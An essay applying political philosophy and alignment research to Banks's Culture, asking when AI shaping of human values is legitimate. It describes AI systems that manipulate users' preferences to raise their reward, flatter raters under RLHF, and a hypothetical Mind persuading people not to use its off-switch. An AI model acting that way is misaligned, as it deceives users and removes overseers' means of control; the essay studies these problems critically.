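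Steven Lukes (2012) explains why such power is easy to miss. He begins with the view that people have power if they win open disagreements. The political scientist Robert Dahl applied this standard to the American city of New Haven, found that different groups won on different issues, and concluded that no elite ruled the city. Critics pointed out that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming to a decision. Lukes added a third dimension of power, which works by shaping what people want so that they have no grievances to raise. In a passage quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013), he asks whether the supreme exercise of power is "to get others to have the desires you want them to have".

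The Culture looks good on the first two kinds of power, since the Hub of Masaq' openly lost the argument about cable cars and anyone may put any issue to a vote. But neither fact is much evidence about the third kind, because no one needs to keep a question off the ballot if people never want to ask it.

Lukes treats power over people as power that damages their interests, and distinguishes it from the beneficent power that parents and teachers are supposed to have. If the Minds' shaping is good for their citizens, it may not be the kind of power he criticises. He also says the most contested part of his view is the idea that power can turn people against their own interests. The anthropologist James Scott, for example, argued that slaves, serfs and prisoners only pretended to accept their position and complained when their masters weren't listening.

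Williams's principle can apply even when the shaping benefits people. If the Minds produced Oda's approval of them, it might not give them a right to shape her values, even if her life is excellent. Her good life would then have to count in their favour other than through her approval.

The Minds could look for approval that they had not produced. The Culture's founders presumably decided to work with AIs before any AI had raised them, but they could not consent for people born later. Approval from newcomers would mean more, and Banks says that individuals, groups and even whole lesser civilisations occasionally join the Culture. Their approval would count for a good deal if Contact had not already steered them towards its values. Even then, they might be approving of abundance and long life, with little idea of how the Minds would raise their children.

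Aytac thinks the principle rules out too much. Some people accept their government because they identify with what it does to others. Suppose a citizen is happy for the Minds to run things at home because she is proud of the Culture's interventions abroad. The principle discounts her acceptance because the Minds' power produced it, even though they haven't coerced her. Aytac would revise the principle so that it discounts acceptance only when domination produces it. Her acceptance would then count if her pride were an accidental result of the Minds' foreign policy, but not if their schools had taught her to be proud in order to keep her loyal, because indoctrination is one of the subtle kinds of domination that Aytac wants to exclude.

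### Why this need not condemn every school

Williams's principle, applied strictly, seems to condemn all education. A democratic state makes children go to school, where they learn that democracy is fair, and most of them grow up believing it, so the state's power has helped to produce their acceptance of it. Williams acknowledges that it is difficult to decide when power has "produced" acceptance. Most pupils start school under some kind of coercion. A good teacher soon makes the coercion unnecessary, but only by persuasion, which is another kind of power.

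Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, proposes testing a belief by asking whether people would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A practical version is to ask whether citizens would keep their views after full disclosure of how those views were shaped. Many beliefs that people learned unwillingly at school would pass, including most of what they learned in geography.

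The answer depends on the standards people use when they examine their beliefs. If they rely on everything they already believe, nearly any belief will pass. If they have to use an outsider's standards, the test adds nothing to the outsider's opinion. Williams imagines people starting from their own beliefs and questioning them one step at a time. In the Culture, they might reason like this:

1. We believe that it is just for the Minds to shape what people value.
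2. We believe this only because the Minds, or teachers they trained, brought us up to.
3. The Minds are in a good position to tell us that the arrangement is just only if it really is just, because their authority as teachers comes from the arrangement.
4. There is a good explanation of why the Minds believe it is just, and the explanation would work equally well if they were wrong.

If citizens get this far and have no other way to assess what the Minds taught them, they no longer have a reason to believe it. Williams thinks the teaching will then look like a method of control.

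Mathematics lessons remain credible under this kind of questioning. Teachers have no obvious reason to teach a theorem unless it is probably true, and the lesson shows pupils how to check it without trusting the teacher. Lessons about democracy can remain credible too, if pupils also read its critics, learn about stolen elections and later get the chance to vote a government out. The Culture teaches that people elsewhere are suffering, which citizens can easily check by visiting them. It is much harder to see how a citizen could check a lesson that the Minds ought to decide what she cares about.

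The fourth step is less damaging to the Minds than to a king. A king who teaches that kings should rule gains wealth from it, while a ship's Mind gains no labour or money by persuading its passengers to trust it. But the Mind might enjoy being in charge, or it might have got its confidence from the Minds that designed it. Either would explain its belief without making the belief true.

Williams contrasts people who can go through these steps with the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers have dulled their ability to reflect so much that they may never wonder whether their society is just. They may therefore have no belief about its justice to give up. Oda would be in a similar position if her upbringing had left her uninterested in who makes decisions, because she could then read a complete account of how the Minds had shaped her and be bored by it.

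### The kind master

Even if the citizens understand how the Minds shaped them and still approve, the political philosopher Philip Pettit would say that they might not be free. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, follows Roman writers who thought that a slave lacked freedom however much latitude the master allowed. In Persuasion, an online magazine, he describes a master so gentle and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave can do almost anything, but only because the master lets him. IEET's *Freedom* gives another of his examples, taken from the eighteenth-century writer Mary Wollstonecraft. A wife with no legal independence might charm her husband into never interfering with her, but she would still depend on his goodwill.

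Unlike Pettit's slave, who might outwit his master, a Culture citizen could never outwit a Mind. For Pettit, freedom requires protection that doesn't depend on what anyone else wants. If the Hub of Oda's Orbital decided to change everyone's political views, its good record wouldn't protect her, so she would need something that could stop it.

Critics of Pettit think that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a Mind that will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost none of it. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's response leaves him with a dilemma. One way out would be to concede that domination doesn't limit a person's freedom if she regards it as consistent with her own best interests. That concession would be dangerous in a shaped society, because the Minds could make their citizens free simply by changing what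 they thought was good for them.

A harder objection is that humans couldn't check a superhuman mind under any arrangement. Suppose Oda's neighbours keep a switch that turns off the Hub. If the Hub wanted to stay on, it could persuade them not to use the switch, or avoid ever alarming them. They could pass a law against secret shaping, but only other Minds could enforce it, so the citizens would depend on those Minds' goodwill. If nothing can end this kind of domination, it may seem unfair to blame the Minds for it.

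But Pettit thinks domination comes in degrees, so it's worth reducing even when nobody can eliminate it. A Hub that has to convince several other Minds and win a public vote before changing the schools has less power over Oda than one that can act alone. Ordinary democracies have a milder version of the problem, because enough citizens acting together could always overpower a neighbour, but laws against assault are still useful.

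Being unstoppable also doesn't give the Minds permission to do whatever they like. A surgeon may have to operate on an unconscious patient who can't consent, but that doesn't entitle her to change the patient's religion during the operation. Likewise, the Minds can't help being stronger than humans, but they can limit what they use that strength for.

### Shaping that nobody can avoid

The Minds could reply that any mind so powerful and so involved in people's lives will change those people's values whatever it does.

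Suppose a child asks the Hub whether the Culture was right to fight the Idirans. The Hub can defend the war, criticise it, explain both sides or decline to answer. It can also predict how many of 1,000 similar children would grow up to support the war after each response.

| What the Hub does | Children who later support the war |
|---|---|
| Defends the war | 800 |
| Explains both sides | 600 |
| Declines to answer | 500 |
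| Criticises the war | 300 |

None of these invented figures shows how many children would support the war if the Hub had no influence on them. Declining to answer is also a choice, and the Hub knows its consequences. Even if the child never asked, she would have grown up beside something that could answer almost any question, which might affect how much she thought for herself.

Lukes's account of the French philosopher Michel Foucault supports a more radical version of the argument. Foucault thought that power both puts pressure on people and helps to form their characters, including their ideas of what is normal. If he was right, there was never an Oda free of all influence whom the Minds could have left alone.

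The argument is persuasive, but it shows only that some shaping is unavoidable. The Hub must either answer the child or not, but it doesn't have to edit her genes to make her support the war, or secretly condition all 1,000 children until they agree. Each additional method needs its own justification.

How much influence is unavoidable also depends on how a society uses its Minds. If the Hub ran the transport and human teachers answered most of the children's questions, the Hub would still influence the children, but probably much less. So if the Minds could have been less involved in people's lives, they can't use that involvement to excuse all their influence.

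We can still ask which effects a Mind aims for, which methods it uses and who can object, but the argument makes it pointless to demand that it have no effect on anyone's values. The Hub can't defend its answer about the war by claiming to be neutral. It might explain both sides because this helps children judge for themselves, or because it wants 600 supporters. It owes the children's parents an honest account of its reason.

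### Five conditions

The arguments so far suggest five conditions that shaping would have to meet to be legitimate.

Williams's test requires disclosure, because people can't reconsider how they came by a value if nobody tells them. A secret programme like the one Crutchfield defends would therefore fail the test. The test also requires more than one source of influence. With only one source, people who begin to doubt their teachers have no other way to assess what they learned and are less likely to notice mistakes.

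People who can leave without too much hardship don't depend entirely on one master's goodwill, which reduces the domination that worries Pettit. Giving citizens a real share in decisions also reduces it, and gives the Minds a better answer to Estlund. They could say that they act on decisions their citizens made, a justification that doesn't depend on the Minds knowing best.

Finally, shaping should be reversible, because even well-meaning Minds can be wrong. This is especially important for children, who can't approve of their upbringing in advance. If they can undo its effects as adults, their choice to keep those effects means more.

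| Condition | In the Culture's favour | Against it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Citizens know about the standard genetic changes and their drug glands | Special Circumstances works in secret, and a drone blackmailed Gurgeh | Partly met |
| More than one source | The information network is free, and up to a tenth of citizens may be travelling in space | Nearly all the Minds share the same basic values | Partly met |
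| Affordable exit | Whole ships and habitats have left | A lone emigrant loses the Culture's technology | Met for groups, not for individuals |
| Reversibility | Adults can change their bodies, and earlier fashions for extreme genetic alteration have passed | Nobody can have a different childhood | Met for bodies, doubtful for values |
| A real share in decisions | Anyone can call a vote, and residents overruled a Hub | Banks calls the levers of power "very short" and describes no vote on shaping | Met on local matters, unclear on shaping |

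The travel figure is less impressive than it looks because most of the travellers, who would number three trillion if they were a tenth of the population, are probably moving between the Culture's own habitats, where they will meet other people whom Minds helped to raise. The changing genetic fashions are more encouraging. Banks writes that people in the era of the novels have returned, "probably temporarily", to bodies closer to the original human form. This suggests that one generation's choice about its children's bodies doesn't bind every later generation, but it doesn't show that people have ever reversed a change in their values.

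Adding up the scores would be misleading, because the conditions depend on one another. Citizens can't vote sensibly on shaping that nobody has told them about. Disclosure does little for someone who can neither leave nor change anything. A shaper could also formally satisfy all five conditions while raising people who would never want to use the rights they provide. The Peace faction left, and the residents of Masaq' voted against their Hub, so the rights to leave and to vote seem to be real. But there is no comparable example of citizens learning how the Minds had shaped them and insisting on a change.

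If all five conditions held in practice, the Minds would have a fairly strong claim to influence adults. The claim would be weaker for children, who can't leave, vote or judge what the Minds disclose. But somebody has to raise children, so the best the Minds could do is make sure they can use all five protections when they grow up.

The Culture does worst on exit for individuals, but this might also be the easiest area to improve. Contact restricts emigrants to protect the societies they join, but people who want to live by themselves wouldn't be joining one. The Minds could build an Orbital for anyone who wanted to leave, with machines too simple to have values of their own. Children born there would grow up without a Mind to teach them. If they later visited the Culture and liked it, the Minds could hardly have produced their approval.

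## How to design an AI that can change what people want

An engineer who accepted all five conditions would still have to decide what goal to give an AI. Telling it to give people what they want isn't enough, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses a short story to explain why. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food, and either request could count as what she wants.

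The problem gets worse if the AI can influence which request Alice makes. Suppose its developers trained it to make her as satisfied as possible in the long run, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely pleased with her assistant, though at the start she would have been horrified by this outcome. The AI changed her values because that was the easiest way to get a high score, even though nobody at the company planned it.

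An AI could end political conflict in the same way. The three residents who wanted 10, 50 and 90 per cent parkland voted for 50, which left them a total of 80 percentage points from what they wanted. Suppose a Mind loses one point a year for each percentage point of distance, and could make all three want 50 per cent for a one-time loss of 200 points, which accounts for effort and resentment. If it leaves them alone, it loses 160 points over two years and 240 over three. A Mind that plans at least three years ahead will therefore change what they want, although its instructions are only to satisfy them.

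### A model in which wants can change

AI researchers often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score. The horizon is the number of steps included in that total.

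In an ordinary MDP, the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions and call the result a dynamic reward MDP, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world outside the person. A single state is s. |
| Θ | The person's possible cognitive states, including wants, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge the AI's actions. A single cognitive state is θ. |
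| A | The actions open to the AI. A single action is a. |
| T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a) | The probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. |
| R_θ(s, a, s′) | The score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to the AI taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. |

T represents the AI's influence, because an action can change the person as well as the world. The reward functions can also represent how a person in one cognitive state judges what would happen in another. For example, a sober woman can object to her friends buying her a sixth drink, even if she knows she would welcome it after the fifth.

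The designer still has to decide which cognitive state's scores count at each step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. They prove that once the designer has chosen how to score a whole history, the designer can rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP. So the mathematics can handle changing wants, but it provides no basis for choosing which ones to serve.

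### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, Bob either has his original outlook or is a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his original outlook by the next step.

| Who is judging | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
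| Bob with his original values | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the AI scores each step by the values Bob has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob still has his original values, and each later one scores +100. Over H steps, showing him a conspiracy theory every time scores −100 + 100 × (H − 1), while leaving him alone scores 10 × H.

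| Steps | Always influence Bob | Always leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 5 | 300 | 50 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

An AI will leave Bob alone if it plans one or two steps ahead, but will convert him if it plans three or more. His original objection counts only in the first step, because after that he no longer holds it.

To conclude that Bob is better off because he dislikes one step out of ten and enjoys the other nine, we have to assume that we can add up the scores of different selves and that a point means the same to each of them. Bob's original self might also exaggerate if he knew how the AI would use his scores. He could rate the first conspiracy theory at −10,000 to protect himself. The conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

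Carroll and colleagues think that many recommender systems, which choose what people see online, roughly follow the real-time rule. Developers reward these systems for clicks and other engagement as they happen, and each click comes from the person's current self. An AI can also change what people want without giving them an argument. In a scenario based on the cooking game *Overcooked*, a player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but comes to enjoy any job by doing it. Each soup needs three onions, so the player has more chances to enjoy carrying onions than delivering soups. To get a high score, a robot could block the plates until the player gives up and starts carrying onions.

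Scoring everything by the values Bob ends up with is even worse, because converting him then scores higher after a single step, by 100 points to 10. Carroll and colleagues liken this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI's finished answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. The raters judge an answer after it has affected them, so an AI can get better ratings by flattering them or hiding information. The analogy simplifies real training, but it helps explain why chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear.

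### Keeping the values someone started with

An AI might seem safer if it judged everything by Bob's initial values. Over ten steps, constant influence would score −1,000 and leaving him alone would score 100, so he would be safe.

However, Bob might already be a conspiracy theorist when the AI first measures his values. By those values, ten steps of conspiracy theories score 1,000 and ten steps of nothing score −1,000. The AI would therefore keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would recover if it stopped for one step. If he recovered anyway, it would convert him again over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, after the society-wide value lock-in that worries MacAskill. Measuring Bob's values again every month might not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

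The same thing could happen with a therapy chatbot. Suppose Charlie endorses some unhealthy habits of thought when developers first learn his preferences. A chatbot trained on those preferences might encourage the habits long after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Initial values are an even worse guide for children, since few people at forty would want an AI that still served what they cared about at five.

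An AI that judges its actions by a person's initial values can also push the person away from those values. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy and he would come to hate it. An AI that served his original ambition would urge him to write poetry, then keep him at it after he had lost that ambition, when he would be miserable and score every step at −10.

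### Planning less far ahead

Since the AI converts Bob only if it plans at least three steps ahead, developers might limit how far ahead it plans. Carroll and colleagues find that this can help, for two reasons. An AI can't learn a manipulation that takes twenty steps if its training counts only the rewards from the next five. And when influencing someone lowers the AI's reward at first, a short-sighted AI may not plan far enough ahead for the later gains to outweigh that loss.

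They also prove a result for a simplified case in which the AI can change a person once, irreversibly. If the average score per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an AI following the real-time rule will make the change once its horizon is long enough. This holds however strong the initial objection is, because the objection lowers the total score by a fixed amount, which shrinks to almost nothing when averaged over enough steps.

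But short horizons can encourage other kinds of influence. Misleading headlines attract more clicks at first but make readers trust the site less over time. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose the misleading headline, while one that looks further ahead can learn that the lost trust outweighs the extra clicks. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A short horizon also prevents an AI from doing useful things that take time, such as teaching someone a difficult subject.

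### Eight possible goals

Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that a designer might give an AI, several of which depend on what would happen if the AI did nothing. They say an AI influences someone if the person's values develop differently than they would have without the AI's actions.

| Goal | Whose values count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His values at each step | The AI converts him | It rewards influence that pays off later |
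| Final reward | The values he ends up with | The AI converts him | Nearly any influence is acceptable if he approves afterwards |
| Initial reward | The values he starts with | The AI leaves him as it found him, even if he was already a conspiracy theorist | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | The values he would have had without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | It can't aim for anything better than those values, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
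| Constrained real-time reward | His values at each step, but the AI must not alter how they develop | The AI leaves him alone | In most of the examples, the AI can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | His values now, with no thought for later | The AI leaves him as it found him | It chooses misleading headlines and can't carry out long plans |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | It depends on the designer's choice | Somebody has to know which values are correct |
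| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | The AI leaves him alone | Often the AI can only do nothing |

All eight objectives either allow influence that seems undesirable or make the AI too cautious to be much use. Calling influence undesirable is a moral judgment, and Carroll and colleagues accept that some readers will judge the examples differently. They rate the AI's behaviour under constrained real-time reward as acceptable or nearly acceptable in all five examples they compare, but this is mostly because the AI does nothing.

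Their own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability." The AI may follow a policy only if every one of the person's possible selves thinks it at least as good as having the AI do nothing. Among those policies, the AI picks one that it couldn't improve for one self without making things worse for another. It could block emails that try to steal Bob's money, because both Bobs would be glad of that, but it couldn't convert him, because his original self would object.

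The rule gives a veto even to selves that would never exist unless somebody created them. Suppose a child could join a sect that despised reading, and would then wish she had never learned. That possible future self would be enough to prevent an AI from teaching her to read. The more ways there are to change a person, the more vetoes there will be. If a Mind could turn a citizen into almost anyone, at least one of her possible selves would object to nearly any given thing it might do.

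Doing nothing isn't always a clear baseline either, since the Hub influences a child even when it declines to answer her question about the Idiran war. Carroll and colleagues admit that the baseline is hard to define in practice. They suggest that designers should be especially careful where it is hard to define, which would be almost everywhere in the Culture.

They are still cautiously optimistic. People have no theory of how to help a friend whose wants are changing, but they usually manage it in ways the friend finds acceptable. An AI might learn to do the same. But a Mind's influence doesn't have the limits that a friend's does, so relying on a rough sense of what is acceptable may be less safe for a Mind.

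### The same numbers for education and corruption

Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can either leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. Exercise energises her, and she then rates being nudged +100 and being left alone −100. Once energised, she even wants the AI to nudge her when she is tired and won't appreciate it.

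Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people think the AI should respect Bob's original values but serve Diana as she is after exercising. A rule based only on the numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so if these people are right about both cases, no such rule can give the right answer in both.

A designer who knows only that someone objected to a change beforehand and approved of it afterwards can't tell whether it was education or manipulation. A pupil who hates practising the piano may later be grateful to the teacher who insisted on it, but a recruit who is frightened of a cult may also later be grateful to the member who wouldn't let him leave.

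One response is to give the AI more information. Bob comes to hold false beliefs, while Diana doesn't. The pupil can ask her teacher for reasons and give up the piano when she grows up. Carroll and colleagues agree that their result depends partly on leaving such details out, but think it would be very hard to include everything that matters. They are probably right about a complete list, but a partial one could still distinguish many cases. Most of the other proposals for dealing with changing wants are attempts to decide what belongs on the list.

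### Asking people how they want to change

People often have views about which wants they should have. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that an AI should take account of these meta-preferences and distinguish two kinds. A man may wish he were free of a racist instinct, which is a preference about what he wants. He may also insist on losing it through friendship and argument instead of a drug in his coffee, which is a preference about how his wants change. An AI that gave him the drug would satisfy the first preference and violate the second.

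Letting Bob object to his own conversion in advance would help. In Carroll and colleagues' model, he can score what the AI does but not the change in himself. They suggest letting reward functions also score changes from one reward function to another. Suppose Bob gives −1,000 to becoming a conspiracy theorist, on top of his other scores. An AI that follows the real-time rule will then leave him alone if it plans 13 or fewer steps ahead. At 14 steps, constant influence earns 200 points and leaving him alone earns 140, so the AI converts him anyway.

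Any fixed penalty only delays this. To protect Bob permanently, the designer would have to treat his meta-preference as a veto that no later benefit can outweigh. But a veto would protect bad values as well as good ones. If Charlie, the therapy patient, was afraid of changing and forbade his chatbot to question his habits of thought, the chatbot could never help him change them.

Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary want. A woman who loves chocolate may vaguely wish she cared less about it. The AI therefore has to weigh the two, and it may not be able to work out how from her meta-preferences. Zinke pointed out that a shaper can also change people's meta-preferences before changing their other wants. Designers could partly deal with this by recording people's meta-preferences before those people have had much contact with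 the AI, but then they risk locking in the views of someone who knew very little about what they were agreeing to.

### What people would want if they were wiser

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" rather than what people want now. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on those wishes where they agreed. Bob's case looks easy by this standard, because a better-informed Bob would presumably not want conspiracy theories.

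Carroll and colleagues treat this as a privileged reward, a goal under which one set of values counts as correct. They doubt anyone could identify it. Developers could try to infer a person's ideal values from what the person says and does now, but they would need an accurate account of every bias to correct for. They could also try to put the person into an ideal state of mind and ask, but nobody can be fully informed and perfectly impartial.

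There may also be no single answer. A woman who studied the history of war and then spent ten years raising children might reach different conclusions than if she had done the two in the opposite order, though both versions of her would know more than she does now. Franklin and colleagues also note that philosophers usually imagine an ideal self who is calm and has plenty of time, but some people feel that their true preferences come out in their most emotional moments. An AI has to rely on a person's meta-preferences even to decide what counts as an improved version of that person.

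These difficulties are greater in a shaped society. If the Minds gave Oda no interest in government, a wiser Oda might know far more about it and still not care. The extrapolation would then preserve the indifference the Minds gave her. Basing it on how she would have turned out with another upbringing might give a different answer, but somebody would have to choose which of the many possible upbringings count.

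She also couldn't check the result. A Mind could tell her that she would agree with it if she were wiser, but she would have to become wiser to find out whether that was true. The theory might still be useful for decisions that leave people free to disagree later. A Mind that wasn't sure what people would ultimately want would have good reason to keep many options open and to avoid making everyone alike.

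### Judging the change by how it happens

Another approach is to look at how people came by their values instead of asking which values are best. In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the abstract of a workshop paper, adds that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect such changes. An AI can therefore go wrong by causing an illegitimate change, such as converting Bob, or by preventing legitimate ones, for example by locking in his current values.

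Ammann provisionally judges a change in what people want by how far they direct it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it along the way. Suppose Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, so he goes to concerts until he begins to hear it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, but only Daniel was in control of how that happened.

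An AI can use this test without deciding whether jazz is any good, which is a great advantage when people disagree about values. The test would forbid a Mind from pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, because nobody could stop or redirect the change once it began. The Mind could still offer people arguments for peace, or a treatment they could ask for and later reverse.

The test is harder to apply to influences that people are free to ignore. Suppose a video site keeps recommending jazz to Finley, who had no opinion about it, and within weeks he is obsessed. He could have closed the page at any time, but he didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the company may have designed the site to make stopping difficult. Ammann regards this as a mixed case. Much of what the Minds do would probably be mixed too, since citizens are free to ignore them but hardly ever do. Small children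 can't direct the growth of their own values at all, so the test needs something extra for them.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and argue that designers should govern how a person's preferences develop over time. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values. In their view, AI systems should keep changes in these layers coherent, grounded in good evidence and endorsed on reflection. They should also limit manipulation and leave people better able to act when the future is uncertain.

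These constraints separate Bob from Diana fairly well. Bob's new outlook rests on bad evidence and probably leaves him less able to deal with the world, while Diana is fitter and has learned nothing false. The layers are useful too, because changing someone's practical goals is much less worrying than changing what they think a good life is. An AI that tells Oda a bridge is closed, for example, changes her practical goal of walking across it.

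But Oda would do well on several of the constraints even if the Minds had shaped her thoroughly. Her wants are unusually coherent, and she endorses them when she reflects. Measuring her preferences could also change them. Kanwal and Tran point out that people often construct a preference when asked about it, and that the wording of the question affects the answer. A system that regularly checked Oda's values to protect them would be one more influence on them. Whoever governed how everyone's preferences changed would have the same power that makes people suspicious of the Minds.

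### Rules for a role

People already accept different kinds of influence from people in different jobs. A history teacher may change a pupil's view of a war, but a taxi driver who took a longer route past the war memorial to change a passenger's view would be overstepping. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. It favours many AI systems with different standards over one powerful system that tries to satisfy humanity's combined preferences.

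In Alice's case, the AI can ask what a good assistant would do, without having to work out which of her selves is the real one. A good human assistant might remind her of what she said earlier, ask whether she has changed her mind, and then order the food. He wouldn't spend six months calming her fears so that she would stop asking for salad.

Agreement doesn't guarantee good standards. As *Position* (2026) points out, majorities have often supported norms that excluded or discriminated against other people. Good standards aren't enough either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes a system that behaves well from one that people have authorised, much as Estlund distinguishes experts from bosses.

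Roles also work best when someone has only one. A Mind may be a citizen's landlord, doctor, librarian, bus driver and oldest friend. A doctor may ask about her drinking and a friend may tease her about her politics, but it would be alarming if one being did both and also taught her children. The Culture could divide these roles among separate machines, some too simple to have opinions. This would be less convenient, but a citizen could then tell which role a machine was playing when it tried to change her mind. She would also have to agree to the standards, and her agreement would mean little if the Minds had taught her which standards to like.

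AI companies have written standards like these for their own assistants. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. On divisive political questions, Anthropic compares Claude's role to a judge's or civil servant's, and wants it to give balanced information and generally not volunteer its own opinions.

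The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda and should take an objective point of view by default. At a user's request, the assistant may write political arguments for a general audience, but not material designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups.

The two companies ask for similar behaviour when a user raises a political question, but they describe the danger differently. Anthropic's rule about disclosure concerns how an assistant influences people, so it would cover one that manipulated Alice for her own good. OpenAI's rule about agendas concerns the assistant's purpose, so it might not cover the assistant that soothed Alice, which had no opinion about fast food to promote.

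Neither rule can do much about influence that the assistant doesn't recognise, because Claude can disclose only what it knows it is doing. A system whose training gave it a habit of soothing people might sincerely describe itself as kind. Developers would have to look for the habit from outside, for example by following a random group of users for a year and comparing changes in their values with changes among people who used a different assistant or none.
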